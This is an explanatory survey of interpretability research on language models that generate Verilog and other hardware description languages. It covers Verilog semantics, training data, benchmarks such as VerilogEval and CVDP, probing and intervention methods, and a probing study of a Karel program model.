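# Interpretability of language models trained on code and hardware description languages

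## What do these models read and write, and what would it mean to interpret them?

Hardware description languages (HDLs), of which Verilog and VHDL are the best known, are formal languages in which engineers describe digital circuits. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants and coding tools, can now write HDL code from a description in English. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found one paper on this task from 2020, 29 from 2024 and 66 from 2025. Far fewer papers examine what such models represent and compute internally when they process a circuit. That work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what models learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this research is needed because developers specify how a neural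 network is trained and then have to discover what it has learned.

### A small circuit in Verilog

The following code describes a register, a small store of bits that loads a new value when a control signal allows it and returns to zero on reset.

```verilog
module reg8 (
    input  wire       clk,
    input  wire       reset,
    input  wire       enable,
    input  wire [7:0] d,
    output reg  [7:0] q,
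    output wire       zero
);
    always @(posedge clk) begin
        if (reset)       q <= 8'd0;
        else if (enable) q <= d;
    end

    assign zero = (q == 8'd0);
endmodule
```

A module is Verilog's basic unit for describing hardware. It has named inputs and outputs, and engineers can place it inside larger modules. The inputs and outputs are signals, which represent wires or stored bits, and `[7:0]` makes a signal eight bits wide. The signal `clk` is the clock, which alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and `posedge clk` is the moment it rises. At each rise, the register `q` becomes zero if `reset` is 1, takes the value of `d` if `reset` is 0 and `enable` is 1, and otherwise keeps its value. The last case follows from the missing final `else`, because a Verilog register that receives no new value at a clock edge keeps its old one.

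The `assign` line describes combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on the present inputs. Here, `zero` is 1 whenever all eight bits of `q` are 0. The `always` block describes sequential logic, which stores state that changes at clock ticks. The two describe separate pieces of hardware that operate at the same time, so exchanging their order in the file changes nothing, unlike software statements that run one after another. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (Baartmans, Ensinger et al., 2025) names concurrency and timing as the main differences between an HDL and an ordinary programming language. Code at this level of detail, with registers and the logic that computes their next values at each tick, is called register-transfer level (RTL) code.

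Larger designs often contain a finite-state machine (FSM), sequential logic that moves among a fixed set of named states. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example that reads a stream of bits and outputs 1 on the cycle after two consecutive ones. It starts in state A, moves to B on a 1 and to C on another 1, stays in C while the ones continue, and returns to A on any 0. It outputs 1 only in state C. The behaviour depends on the transitions, not on the letters used to name the states.

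Engineers check that the RTL does what the specification requires before synthesis, which automatically translates it into logic gates. Other tools then place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. Engineers usually check the RTL by simulation, in which a program runs the design on inputs from a test bench and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If they match, the design counts as functionally correct, though the test covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. For example, if the two conditions in `reg8` were swapped so that `enable` came first, the circuit would load `d` when both signals are 1 instead of clearing itself, but would otherwise behave identically. A test bench that never sets both signals to 1 at the same time would pass the faulty version.

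Formal equivalence checking closes this gap by using symbolic methods to prove that two circuits agree for all input states, but it takes more computation and works only where a trusted reference design exists (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, *VeriInteresting*, 2026). The code for functionally equivalent circuits may look quite different. For example, the whole `if` statement above could become the single line `q <= reset ? 8'd0 : enable ? d : q;` without changing how the hardware behaves.

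### How a model comes to write Verilog

Most specialised HDL models begin as general code models. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of English and software and fine-tune it (train it further) on a much smaller collection of Verilog. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), the first paper from the group behind the VeriGen models, established this approach. The group searched a snapshot of more than 2.8 million GitHub repositories, removed near-duplicates, very long files and files without a complete module, and kept about 50,000 files, totalling about 300 megabytes. Passages from 70 Verilog textbooks brought the collection to 400 megabytes. The group then fine-tuned five models with between 345 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On 17 problems in the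 style of classroom exercises, every model did better after fine-tuning than before, and a fine-tuned open model passed the functional tests more often than OpenAI's Codex, a leading commercial code model of the time.

Developers have turned to synthetic training data because hardware code is scarce. Baartmans and colleagues list 1.2 million Verilog files on GitHub against 155 million Java files, and companies keep most serious hardware designs private. RTLCoder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters that appears in many comparisons, was trained on examples that its developers generated with the help of GPT. For *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) filtered about five million public scripts down to 157,000, then used other language models to expand these into 1.7 million training examples, including incomplete and deliberately broken designs paired with correct ones. CodeV and CL-Verilog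 are also open code models with further training on Verilog. Some newer models also get feedback from hardware tools. Collini and colleagues describe VeriReason, which was trained with test-bench results as a reward, and the VeriThoughts models, which were trained on formally verified code and written-out reasoning.

A model made this way has processed far more software code than hardware descriptions. Whatever researchers find inside a "Verilog model" may therefore come from its earlier training rather than from its fine-tuning on Verilog.

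### VerilogEval and CVDP

VerilogEval, a benchmark from NVIDIA researchers, consists of 156 problems from the teaching website HDLBits, from single gates to FSMs. Its first version, released in 2023, presented each problem as a module to complete. The second version, which Pinckney, Batten and colleagues describe, adds prompts in question-and-answer form and sorts failures by cause, such as a syntax error or a reset that acts at once when it should wait for the clock. An open-source simulator, Icarus Verilog, compares each generated module with a reference solution. The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. Suppose a model produces n answers to a problem and c of them pass. If someone draws k of the n answers at random, the first fails with probability (n − c)/n, the second then fails with probability (n − c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The problem's score is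 the chance that the k answers do not all fail,

$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i},$$

and the benchmark averages this over its problems. With 20 answers of which 5 pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is about 0.81, so a score means little without its k.

When the benchmark launched in 2023, the best model, GPT-4, had a pass@1 of 43.5% on the human-written problem descriptions. NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex at 89% on the same version. Deng and colleagues call the older benchmarks saturated. The open models whose internals researchers can examine are considerably weaker. On the 2024 question-and-answer version, RTLCoder passed 34% of the problems, while GPT-4o passed 63%.

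*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP; Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark. Experienced hardware engineers wrote its 783 problems, which fall into 13 categories, including writing, modifying and debugging code, building tests, and answering questions about a design. At the time, no model exceeded 34% pass@1 on code generation. According to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), 617 of the problems call for a single answer, and 302 of those ask for RTL code and need no commercial simulator. The other 166 are for agents, systems in which a model can run tools and revise its work.

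*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports the newest single-pass results. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 58.61%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.66% and GPT Codex-5.3 scored 49.67%. Models released since then may well do better. On the agentic problems, Gemini's score fell from 47.39% without tools to 42.39% with a compiler and simulator, and stricter step-by-step instructions only brought it back to 47.61%. For every model and set-up, in at least half of the failures the agent had finished its work but the Verilog was wrong.

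NVIDIA reports a much higher average, 97.1% over nine CVDP categories, for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model inside the ACE-RTL agent. That figure measures something different because the agent, as Deng and colleagues describe it, runs each candidate design against the benchmark's own test harness and feeds the errors into the next attempt. The final score therefore comes from the same tests that guided the repairs. The benchmark is still changing. Version 1.1.0 added 100 problems for agents in June 2026, some of them larger than before, according to Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*. Berke (2026) announced a public leaderboard the following month in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*.

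All the simulation scores depend on the quality of the test benches, which can miss faults. *GateTruth* (2026) planted small faults in known-good designs from a third benchmark, RTLLM, and counted how many the supplied test benches caught. The median across 46 designs was 74.0%. *GateTruth* could not repeat the audit on CVDP because its public release contains no usable reference designs. After a manual review of VerilogEval's 156 problems, *Veri-Sure* (2026) concludes that a model can score well by mastering local syntax patterns and short combinational reasoning, and still fail on timing and stateful control. An interpretability study that sorts a model's outputs into correct and incorrect therefore inherits the test bench's mistakes, and a high score leaves open whether the model understands circuits at all.

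### Explaining the design and explaining the model

The hardware literature uses "interpretability" in two ways. Baartmans and colleagues write about design interpretability, meaning how easily engineers can read, explain and modify a hardware design, and expressly distinguish it from model interpretability. They cite figures showing that verification takes up to 70% of the chip design cycle, and that debugging, which involves a great deal of reading code and simulator logs, takes 44% of verification. A language model that turns Verilog into clear English would save some of that time. Researchers can judge the model's descriptions by comparing them with a human expert's, as DeepRTL does for 100 designs.

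Model interpretability studies the network that wrote the description or the code. A model might explain `reg8` correctly without showing how it arrived at the explanation. It might track the reset and enable conditions, or it might match the text to similar registers in its training data and reproduce the comment that usually goes with them. From here on, "interpretability" means the study of the model.

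### Inside a transformer

The open HDL models that researchers examine are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are common character sequences that each have a numeric identifier. A tokenizer may keep `module` whole and split `posedge` into pieces. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats these steps until the module is complete.

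Inside, every token has its own vector of numbers, and a stack of layers modifies it step by step. Barez and colleagues describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel from which the parts of the network read and to which they write. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

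$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and all earlier contributions. Researchers can therefore ask what a single part contributed.

The attention module consists of attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over the earlier tokens and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current one. While the model writes the body of `reg8`, one head could copy the width of `q` from the port list. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. An activation is the vector that any of these parts produces for a given token. Even an old model such as CodeGen-16B, the largest that Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned, has 34 layers with 24 heads each, or 816 heads, and its residual stream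 holds 6,144 numbers for every token at every layer.

Individual numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now look for features, which are typically directions in the space of activations. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's strength must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must affect the model's behaviour. Many studies show only that the feature's strength predicts the concept.

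### Methods, and what each can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher feeds a model many modules, half with a synchronous reset, which waits for the clock edge as in `reg8`, and half with an asynchronous reset, which acts at once. The researcher records the activation at the last token of each module and trains a linear classifier to tell the two halves apart. High accuracy on new modules shows that the activations correlate with the reset type. That accuracy may have little to do with what the circuit means, though, because an asynchronous reset normally comes with the words `or posedge reset` in the code, and a probe that detects those words would be just as accurate. A control task measures how much of the accuracy comes from such sources. The researcher can train the same probe on random labels to see how much it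 memorises, or train a comparable classifier on the bare text to see whether the activations add anything.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without a list of properties fixed in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list $f$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In its plain form

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

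and training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in many features at once. The hope is that each feature has one meaning, say "this is a reset condition". A researcher usually assigns the meaning by reading the texts on which the feature is most active, and that again is correlational evidence.

In causal tests, researchers change something inside the network and observe the result. Ablation switches off a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, to see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output moves towards the first. If the texts differ only in the type of reset, such a shift links the activation to that difference.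 Steering changes activations during generation, often by adding a fixed vector, to push the output towards a chosen result. This can show that the vector alters behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on the vector's direction, because a large enough push will disturb almost any output.

Attribution assigns shares of an output to input tokens, model components or training examples. Attention weights and similarity scores are correlational, while gradients estimate the effect of a very small change. Researchers can test an attribution causally by deleting the token, ablating the component or retraining the model without the example.

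Even a sound intervention can lead to wrong conclusions. Barez and colleagues point out that a confirmed mechanism may be one of several that jointly produce a behaviour, and that locating a computation does not guarantee control over it. Other parts of the network may compensate when a head is ablated, so removing a head that matters may do no visible harm. An effect found in one model may also be absent in another.

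### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a study of an HDL model can support is that researchers can decode information about the circuit from the model's activations. A probe with suitable control tasks is enough to support this claim. For `reg8`, researchers might be able to decode whether the register has an enable signal, even after they rename `enable` to `x7` and rewrite the block to remove any other telltale words. Without such precautions, the probe may have found information only about the text.

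The claim that the model uses this information is stronger and requires evidence from intervention, because a network can carry a property through all its layers without the property affecting the next token. If a direction in the activations represents "has an enable signal", then suppressing it while the model writes the `always` block should make the model omit the enable condition without changing the reset, the bit widths or the syntax. If everything gets worse, the researcher has damaged the model and learned little about enable signals.

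The strongest claim is that the model computes the circuit's behaviour. Given `reg8` and a sequence of inputs, a simulator computes the value of `q` at each clock tick. If the model did the same, its activations would pass through states that correspond to those values, for unfamiliar circuits as well as textbook ones, and replacing one internal value with another would change the predicted later outputs as the circuit's rules require. Success at writing Verilog, even a 90% score on VerilogEval, does not establish this, because a model can produce a working register by reproducing a common token sequence, without working out what the register does on any particular input.

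## Why is the meaning of a circuit hard to find in a model?

Before researchers can look for a circuit's behaviour inside a model, they have to decide what to look for and where. In most software, the order of the lines roughly matches the order of events, so a researcher can ask what a variable holds after line three. Verilog text corresponds less closely to what the hardware does.

### Two registers that trade places

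Suppose that register `a` holds 0, register `b` holds 1, and the clock rises.

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    a <= b;
    b <= a;
end
```

The sign `<=` marks a non-blocking assignment. The simulator computes both right-hand sides from the old values before updating the registers, so `a` and `b` swap values, with `a` becoming 1 and `b` becoming 0.

With `=`, the assignments are blocking. Each takes effect before the next line runs, as in most software, so the order of the lines matters. The line `a = b` sets `a` to 1, and `b = a` then copies that 1 back into `b`, so the original 0 is lost.

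| Body of the block | `a` after the edge | `b` after the edge | Rule for the next values of (`a`, `b`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a <= b; b <= a;` | 1 | 0 | (`b`, `a`) |
| `b <= a; a <= b;` | 1 | 0 | (`b`, `a`) |
| `a = b; b = a;` | 1 | 1 | (`b`, `b`) |
| `b = a; a = b;` | 0 | 0 | (`a`, `a`) |

The non-blocking circuit swaps `a` and `b` again at every later clock edge, while both blocking circuits stop changing after the first. If `a` and `b` start out equal, all four versions always behave identically.

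Reversing the two non-blocking lines in `a <= b; b <= a;` changes four letters but leaves the circuit the same, while deleting the two `<` characters produces a different circuit. Similar text therefore does not always mean similar circuits. If a probe is trained to separate swapping blocks from copying blocks, and only the swapping blocks use `<=`, it only has to detect that sign. A fairer set would also include `t = a; a = b; b = t;`, which swaps with blocking assignments, and `a <= b; b <= b;`, which copies with non-blocking ones. But the probe could then use the extra variable `t` to identify swaps, so the researcher needs several ways of writing each circuit and has to test the probe on ways it did not see in training.

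Good coding style makes a circuit's meaning harder to find in a model. According to NVIDIA, the rules that hardware tools commonly enforce include using non-blocking assignments for sequential logic in clocked blocks and blocking assignments for combinational logic. In training data that follows these rules, `posedge` nearly always appears with the non-blocking operator, `<=`. A model can learn to write the right operator from this association alone, without representing when registers change.

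### From text to hardware

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) describes a mismatch between models that generate code token by token and hardware whose parts act concurrently. The same mismatch affects experiments on models that read code. If the `assign zero` line in `reg8`, the register from the previous section, stood above the `always` block, the circuit would be the same, but the model would process that line before any rule for how `q` changes. A probe may fail there only because it is applied too early in the file. Activation patching has a related difficulty, because the same line follows different text in the two versions of the file.

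A circuit's behaviour also unfolds over clock cycles, so its label can depend on how many cycles a researcher checks. One of NVIDIA's examples is a counter that should run from 0 to 9 and return to 0. A faulty version tests for `cnt >= 10` instead of `cnt == 9`, so it reaches 10 before it returns. After a reset, the two circuits agree for nine clock edges and differ at the tenth. A researcher who labels circuits by their first eight cycles would put these two in the same class. Using twelve cycles would put them in different classes, without any change to their code or the model's activations.

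Much of a design lies in the connections between modules, and some of the hardware is not written out separately in the code. The following loop chains together `N` copies of `reg8`, each passing its value to the next.

```verilog
genvar i;
generate
    for (i = 0; i < N; i = i + 1) begin : stage
        reg8 r (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .enable(enable),
                .d(bus[i]), .q(bus[i+1]), .zero());
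    end
endgenerate
```

`N` is a parameter, a constant that the designer sets when using the module. Changing `N` from 4 to 64 changes only one number in the text, but the chain then stores 512 bits instead of 32 and, as long as `enable` stays at 1, delays its input by 64 clock edges instead of four. No token stands for the 37th register, so a researcher has no obvious activation to examine to find out whether the model represents that register's contents. The text of `reg8` also doesn't show that the module is used here as one stage of a delay line, so an experiment that splits a design into separate modules removes that information from the model's input.

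The opposite difficulty is that many texts describe one circuit, and a reader who compares texts can miss what matters to the hardware. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Generating RTL Design Specifications*, asked models to describe Verilog designs in English and scored the descriptions in several ways. In one, a language model judged how closely a description agreed with a reference. In another, a model rebuilt the circuit from the description alone, and a test bench checked the result. For GPT-5 Codex on the RTLLM benchmark, the judged similarity stayed near 94% under three different prompts, while the share of rebuilt circuits that passed rose from 42% to 76%. Some of that rise may have occurred because the fuller prompts asked for port names and widths. A rebuilt module may not connect to the test bench without these details, yet leaving them out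 did not noticeably lower the similarity score.

The wording of the request also matters. VerilogEval's original release described its circuits in two ways, with descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote from the reference code and descriptions that people wrote to express what each circuit is for. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 passed 60% with the machine-written descriptions and 43.5% with the human ones, while RTLCoder fell from 62.5% to 36.7%. The machine-written descriptions often follow the code closely, so an interpretability experiment that uses them may mostly capture how a model translates sentences into Verilog, rather than how it works out which circuit would meet a need.

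Some properties of a circuit do not appear in its Verilog text. The speed of a chip depends on its critical path, the slowest route that a signal must travel between clock edges, and its cost depends partly on its area. Baartmans and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a module with two outputs, `e = a & b & c & d` and `f = a + b + c`, and asked for the critical path. The model chose the path to `e`, which has more operations. The path to `f` is slower, because an adder has to pass carries from bit to bit. A probe for delay could similarly rely on the length of expressions and still score well on designs where longer expressions happen to be slower. The probe's labels must come from synthesis or later design steps, and they depend on the tool's settings and the library of gates as well as on the Verilog.

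### Long designs and short benchmarks

Hardware descriptions are also long. Baartmans and colleagues counted tokens for four algorithms in C, in hand-written Verilog, and in Verilog that a high-level synthesis (HLS) tool generated from the C code.

| Algorithm | C | Hand-written Verilog | Generated Verilog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matrix multiplication | 252 | 18,423 | 224,289 |
| Sobel filter (finds edges in images) | 557 | 2,031 | 39,849 |
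| Bellman–Ford (finds shortest paths) | 1,440 | 5,156 | 47,335 |
| SHA-256 (computes a cryptographic hash) | 2,683 | 9,290 | 260,356 |

The hand-written Verilog is about three and a half times as long as the C code for three of the algorithms, and 73 times as long for matrix multiplication. The C and hand-written Verilog versions came from GitHub, so the ratios partly reflect how different people chose to build each design. The generated versions are between 9 and 28 times as long as the hand-written ones, and two of them exceed the 200,000-token limit of Claude 3, a long-context model from 2024.

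Many benchmarks for writing or understanding Verilog contain no design longer than 2,048 tokens, according to Baartmans and colleagues. Of the four hand-written designs above, only the Sobel filter would fit, with 17 tokens to spare. Training sets can have the same limit. For *DeepRTL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) split modules longer than 2,048 tokens into blocks and discarded any block that was still too long.

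Short modules suit interpretability research because a researcher can record every activation and read the whole circuit. By contrast, a network with the dimensions of CodeGen-16B would produce about 47 billion numbers in its residual stream alone when processing the generated matrix multiplier. But a signal's declaration and the logic that uses it are close together in a short module. An attention head that links them there may not do so across 10,000 tokens and several module boundaries, so researchers would have to retest findings from short modules on larger designs.

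### Where models fail

NVIDIA tested 17 models on the original VerilogEval problems, giving each model ten attempts per problem, and sorted the failures by the stage at which they appeared. A syntactic error stops the parser. A semantic error gets past the parser but breaks a fixed rule of the language or the tools, for example by assigning a value to a wire inside an `always` block. A functional error appears only when the circuit fails its test bench. NVIDIA calls a functional error solvable if at least one of the model's ten attempts passed, and unsolvable otherwise.

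| Model | Passed | Functional, unsolvable | Functional, solvable | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 66.3% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 57.4% |

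Gemini 3 Pro and CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, a small model with Verilog training, have nearly the same pass rate but fail for different reasons. Most of Gemini's failures never reached simulation, while most of CodeV's compiled and then behaved wrongly. An experiment that only compares activations for passing and failing code would mostly measure syntax in Gemini and circuit behaviour in CodeV.

Pass rates also vary with the type of circuit. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 100% of its attempts at arithmetic problems but 71.7% at sequential logic, a category that includes flip-flops (one-bit registers) and edge detectors. NVIDIA also describes finite state machines (FSMs) as hard for every family of models, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on them, above its overall score. The description does fit weaker models such as CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, which scored 47.2%.

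*LLM-FSM* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on larger state machines, using 1,000 generated problems with between 4 and 59 states. A program draws a random graph of states and transitions, and GPT-5 turns it into a plausible controller with a description in English. An equivalence check removes descriptions from which a model cannot recover the original machine. Across 18 models, most of them from 2025, the average pass rate for writing RTL directly was 65.2% on the smallest machines, 41.2% on the middle group and 21.5% on the largest. The best model on this task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fell from 95.5% to 70.0%. Some of the models' circuits left a state a cycle too early or too late, and others had missing, extra or reordered transitions.

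Length, rather than trouble keeping track of states, could account for much of this decline, though probably not all of it. As the problems get larger, the average description grows from 409 to 1,265 words, and the reference code from 155 to 501 lines. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per line and passes a fraction $p$ of the small problems, it should pass about $p^{501/155}$ of the large ones. Applied to each of the 18 models, this rough rule predicts an average pass rate of about 35% on the largest machines. The measured average is lower, at 21.5%.

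In *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) manually classified 306 faulty VerilogEval answers from five models. They attributed 41 to a lack of RTL programming knowledge, meaning the model understood the task and would probably have solved it in Python. The most common of these mistakes was assigning to a wire in an `always` block. In others, the model confused a `generate` loop, which creates copies of hardware, with an ordinary loop inside a clocked block. More of the errors came from misreading the specification. The models misunderstood timing, state machines or bit order, misread tables and waveforms, or interpreted an ambiguous sentence differently from the reference design.

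### Why a failure does not reveal its cause

The three studies explain overlapping failures differently. Wu and colleagues describe the failures they found as a weakness in finite-state reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most errors come from missing domain knowledge rather than limited reasoning. NVIDIA holds that what a model learned in its original training limits how well it can perform. All three explanations concern something inside the model, but the evidence for them comes only from its outputs.

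A model's output may not show why the model made a mistake. Kong and colleagues describe a task in which a circuit had to detect a pulse, an input that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and output 1 in the pulse's final cycle. Two models produced circuits that responded after that cycle. One stored the output in a register, which added a delay, and the other tied the output to a state that the machine entered only after the pulse. Kong and colleagues say that both models misread the specification in the same way. That may be right, but a model could also interpret the timing correctly and then overlook the delay that its register adds. Either error would produce the same code and the same late signal in testing.

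Zhang and colleagues discuss a model's code for a circuit that must remember every change of an input from 1 to 0 until a reset. The code correctly stored the previous input but also cleared it during the reset, so the circuit could miss a change just afterwards. They attribute this error to a lack of knowledge about tracking earlier signals. The model would make the same error if it had learned to clear every register on reset. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could look for a representation of the previous input inside the model and test whether changing it alters the reset code.

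Wu and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge of Verilog from the ability to design the state machine. Instead of RTL, the model wrote a structured list of states and transitions, which a fixed program translated into hardware code. If Verilog were the main obstacle, scores should have risen. The average barely changed, from 42.6% to 42.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 59.0% to 70.4% and GPT-5 mini fell from 65.0% to 41.5%. The list has strict formatting rules of its own, so a model that no longer had to write Verilog could still fail on the format.

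It is also hard to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a model about circuits. CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, makes functional errors in 28.5% of attempts, compared with 24.1% for the original. NVIDIA takes this pattern to mean that fine-tuning teaches models to write code that compiles without giving them new hardware understanding. But far more of the fine-tuned model's attempts reach simulation, and about 70% of those pass, compared with 33% for the original. These pass rates could mean that the model learned something about circuits, or that syntax errors used to hide correct ideas about the easier problems.

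The label "unsolvable" can also mislead. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. All 17 models failed on the same six of the 156 problems, which NVIDIA attributes to complex reasoning over time or non-standard specifications. But one of the six requires only eight flip-flops with a shared clock, which is simpler than `reg8`, so a hidden requirement in the reference design seems a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found VerilogEval cases in which the reference design set registers to a starting value that the description never mentioned, so a reasonable answer failed. Two of the ten problems on multiplexers (circuits that select one of several inputs) are among the six, so no model could exceed 80% in that category. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%.

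Designs that pass their tests can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of the generated designs that passed RTLLM's test benches failed formal verification. They also note that a failed test shows that an error exists but not where it began. The error may arise when the model processes the specification, selects a state encoding, or writes the last operator, and a researcher would need to examine different tokens in each case.

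### Which token, and which clock cycle?

A probe needs labelled examples that pair an activation with the property it is supposed to represent. In software, a simple choice is to pair the activation at the end of a line with the variables' values after that line has run, and studies of ordinary program code use pairings of this kind. Verilog has no such default. In `reg8`, the name `q` appears once in the port list, twice in the `always` block and once in the `assign` line. None of these places has a fixed value of `q`, because the value depends on the clock cycle and the inputs so far, while the text stays the same.

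Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a property that holds for all cycles, such as whether the register has an enable signal, and probing for it at the end of the module, when the model has seen all the code. These labels are easy to define, but they support only claims about the circuit's structure. To study values, a researcher can add a list of inputs to the prompt, ask the model to predict the output at each cycle, and use a simulator to get the correct values. The researcher still has to probe the model before it writes each value, because afterwards the probe can read the value from the text.

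The correct label for a line of code can depend on other lines. When Liu and colleagues prepared training data for DeepRTL, they removed comments that described more than the line they were attached to. For example, they removed a comment on `O = I1;` saying that the output receives `I1` when `S` is high, because `S` does not appear in that line. This rule is sensible for teaching a model to describe isolated lines, but an interpretability researcher would want to keep such comments, since a model that follows the circuit should represent the condition on `S` from earlier code in its activations at this line.

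A researcher who tries every position can mistake a lucky result for a real one. A module of 100 tokens in a network with 34 layers has 3,400 places to look. If the researcher trains a separate probe at each place for a yes-or-no property and tests it on 100 balanced examples, a useless probe will average 50% accuracy, but the best of 3,400 useless probes would reach about 67% by luck if their errors were independent. The researcher therefore has to choose the place using one set of modules and measure accuracy on another.

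The register swap also shows that some labels are more informative than others. Just after the simulator processes `a <= b`, `a` still holds 0 but is scheduled to become 1, so either value is a defensible label. By the end of the clock edge `a` holds 1, but it would also hold 1 if the model wrongly treated the assignments as blocking, as in software. A probe that correctly reads `a` therefore cannot show which rule the model followed. A probe that reads `b` can, because `b` is 0 under the hardware rule and 1 under the software rule.

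## What has been found inside models of ordinary program code?

Lines of ordinary program code mostly run in order, which makes it easier than with Verilog to test whether a language model represents what a program does.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024; first posted in 2023) reports an early experiment with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The version of Karel used has five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It has no loops or conditions, so every instruction produces exactly one new state.

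They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program. It left out the intermediate grids. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these texts, using only next-token prediction. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid in 92.4% of test cases.

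Jin and Rinard tested whether the model represents the robot's state while it writes a program. They recorded the activations at each instruction, averaged them over the layers, and ran the unfinished program to get the true state. They then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stands directly ahead. Measured by the geometric mean of the three accuracies, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a one-layer MLP 79.1% and a two-layer MLP 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' scores closely tracked the share of correct programs as both rose.

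The probe's high scores early in training came from the model's repetitive output. At one point the model produced nine `pickMarker` instructions for every request, so the robot never moved and the probe had almost nothing to learn.

Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the program had not yet reached. For the state two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for a baseline that predicts no change from the current state. For the state one instruction ahead, the baseline scored higher, at 83.9% to the probe's 79.2%. The baseline has the advantage of using the exact current state, but the evidence that the model plans ahead is still weak.

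### Changing what the instructions mean

A more serious worry is that the probes did the work. Suppose the activations hold only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far. A sufficiently powerful probe, trained on the true states, could learn to execute that list itself. Training a probe on random labels would not expose this, because random labels also destroy the regular link between instructions and states that such a probe would exploit. Jin and Rinard therefore kept the link regular and changed its content:

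1. They kept the programs that the model had written and the activations recorded along the way.
2. They gave the instructions new meanings. In one version, left and right trade places. In another, all five change: `move` turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `putMarker` turns it left.
3. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which gave new states.
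4. They trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations.

Suppose a robot facing north runs the program `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it ends one square to the east, facing east, and with left and right swapped, one square to the west, facing west. With all five instructions reassigned, it moves one square north and then turns to face west. If the activations hold only a list of instructions, a new probe should learn any of these rules about equally well. If they hold the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probes should do worse, and worst where the new state is hardest to derive from the old one.

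| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fall in the predicted order for every probe, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents some of the original semantics. The scores fall least for the two-layer probe, which has the most capacity to compute states itself.

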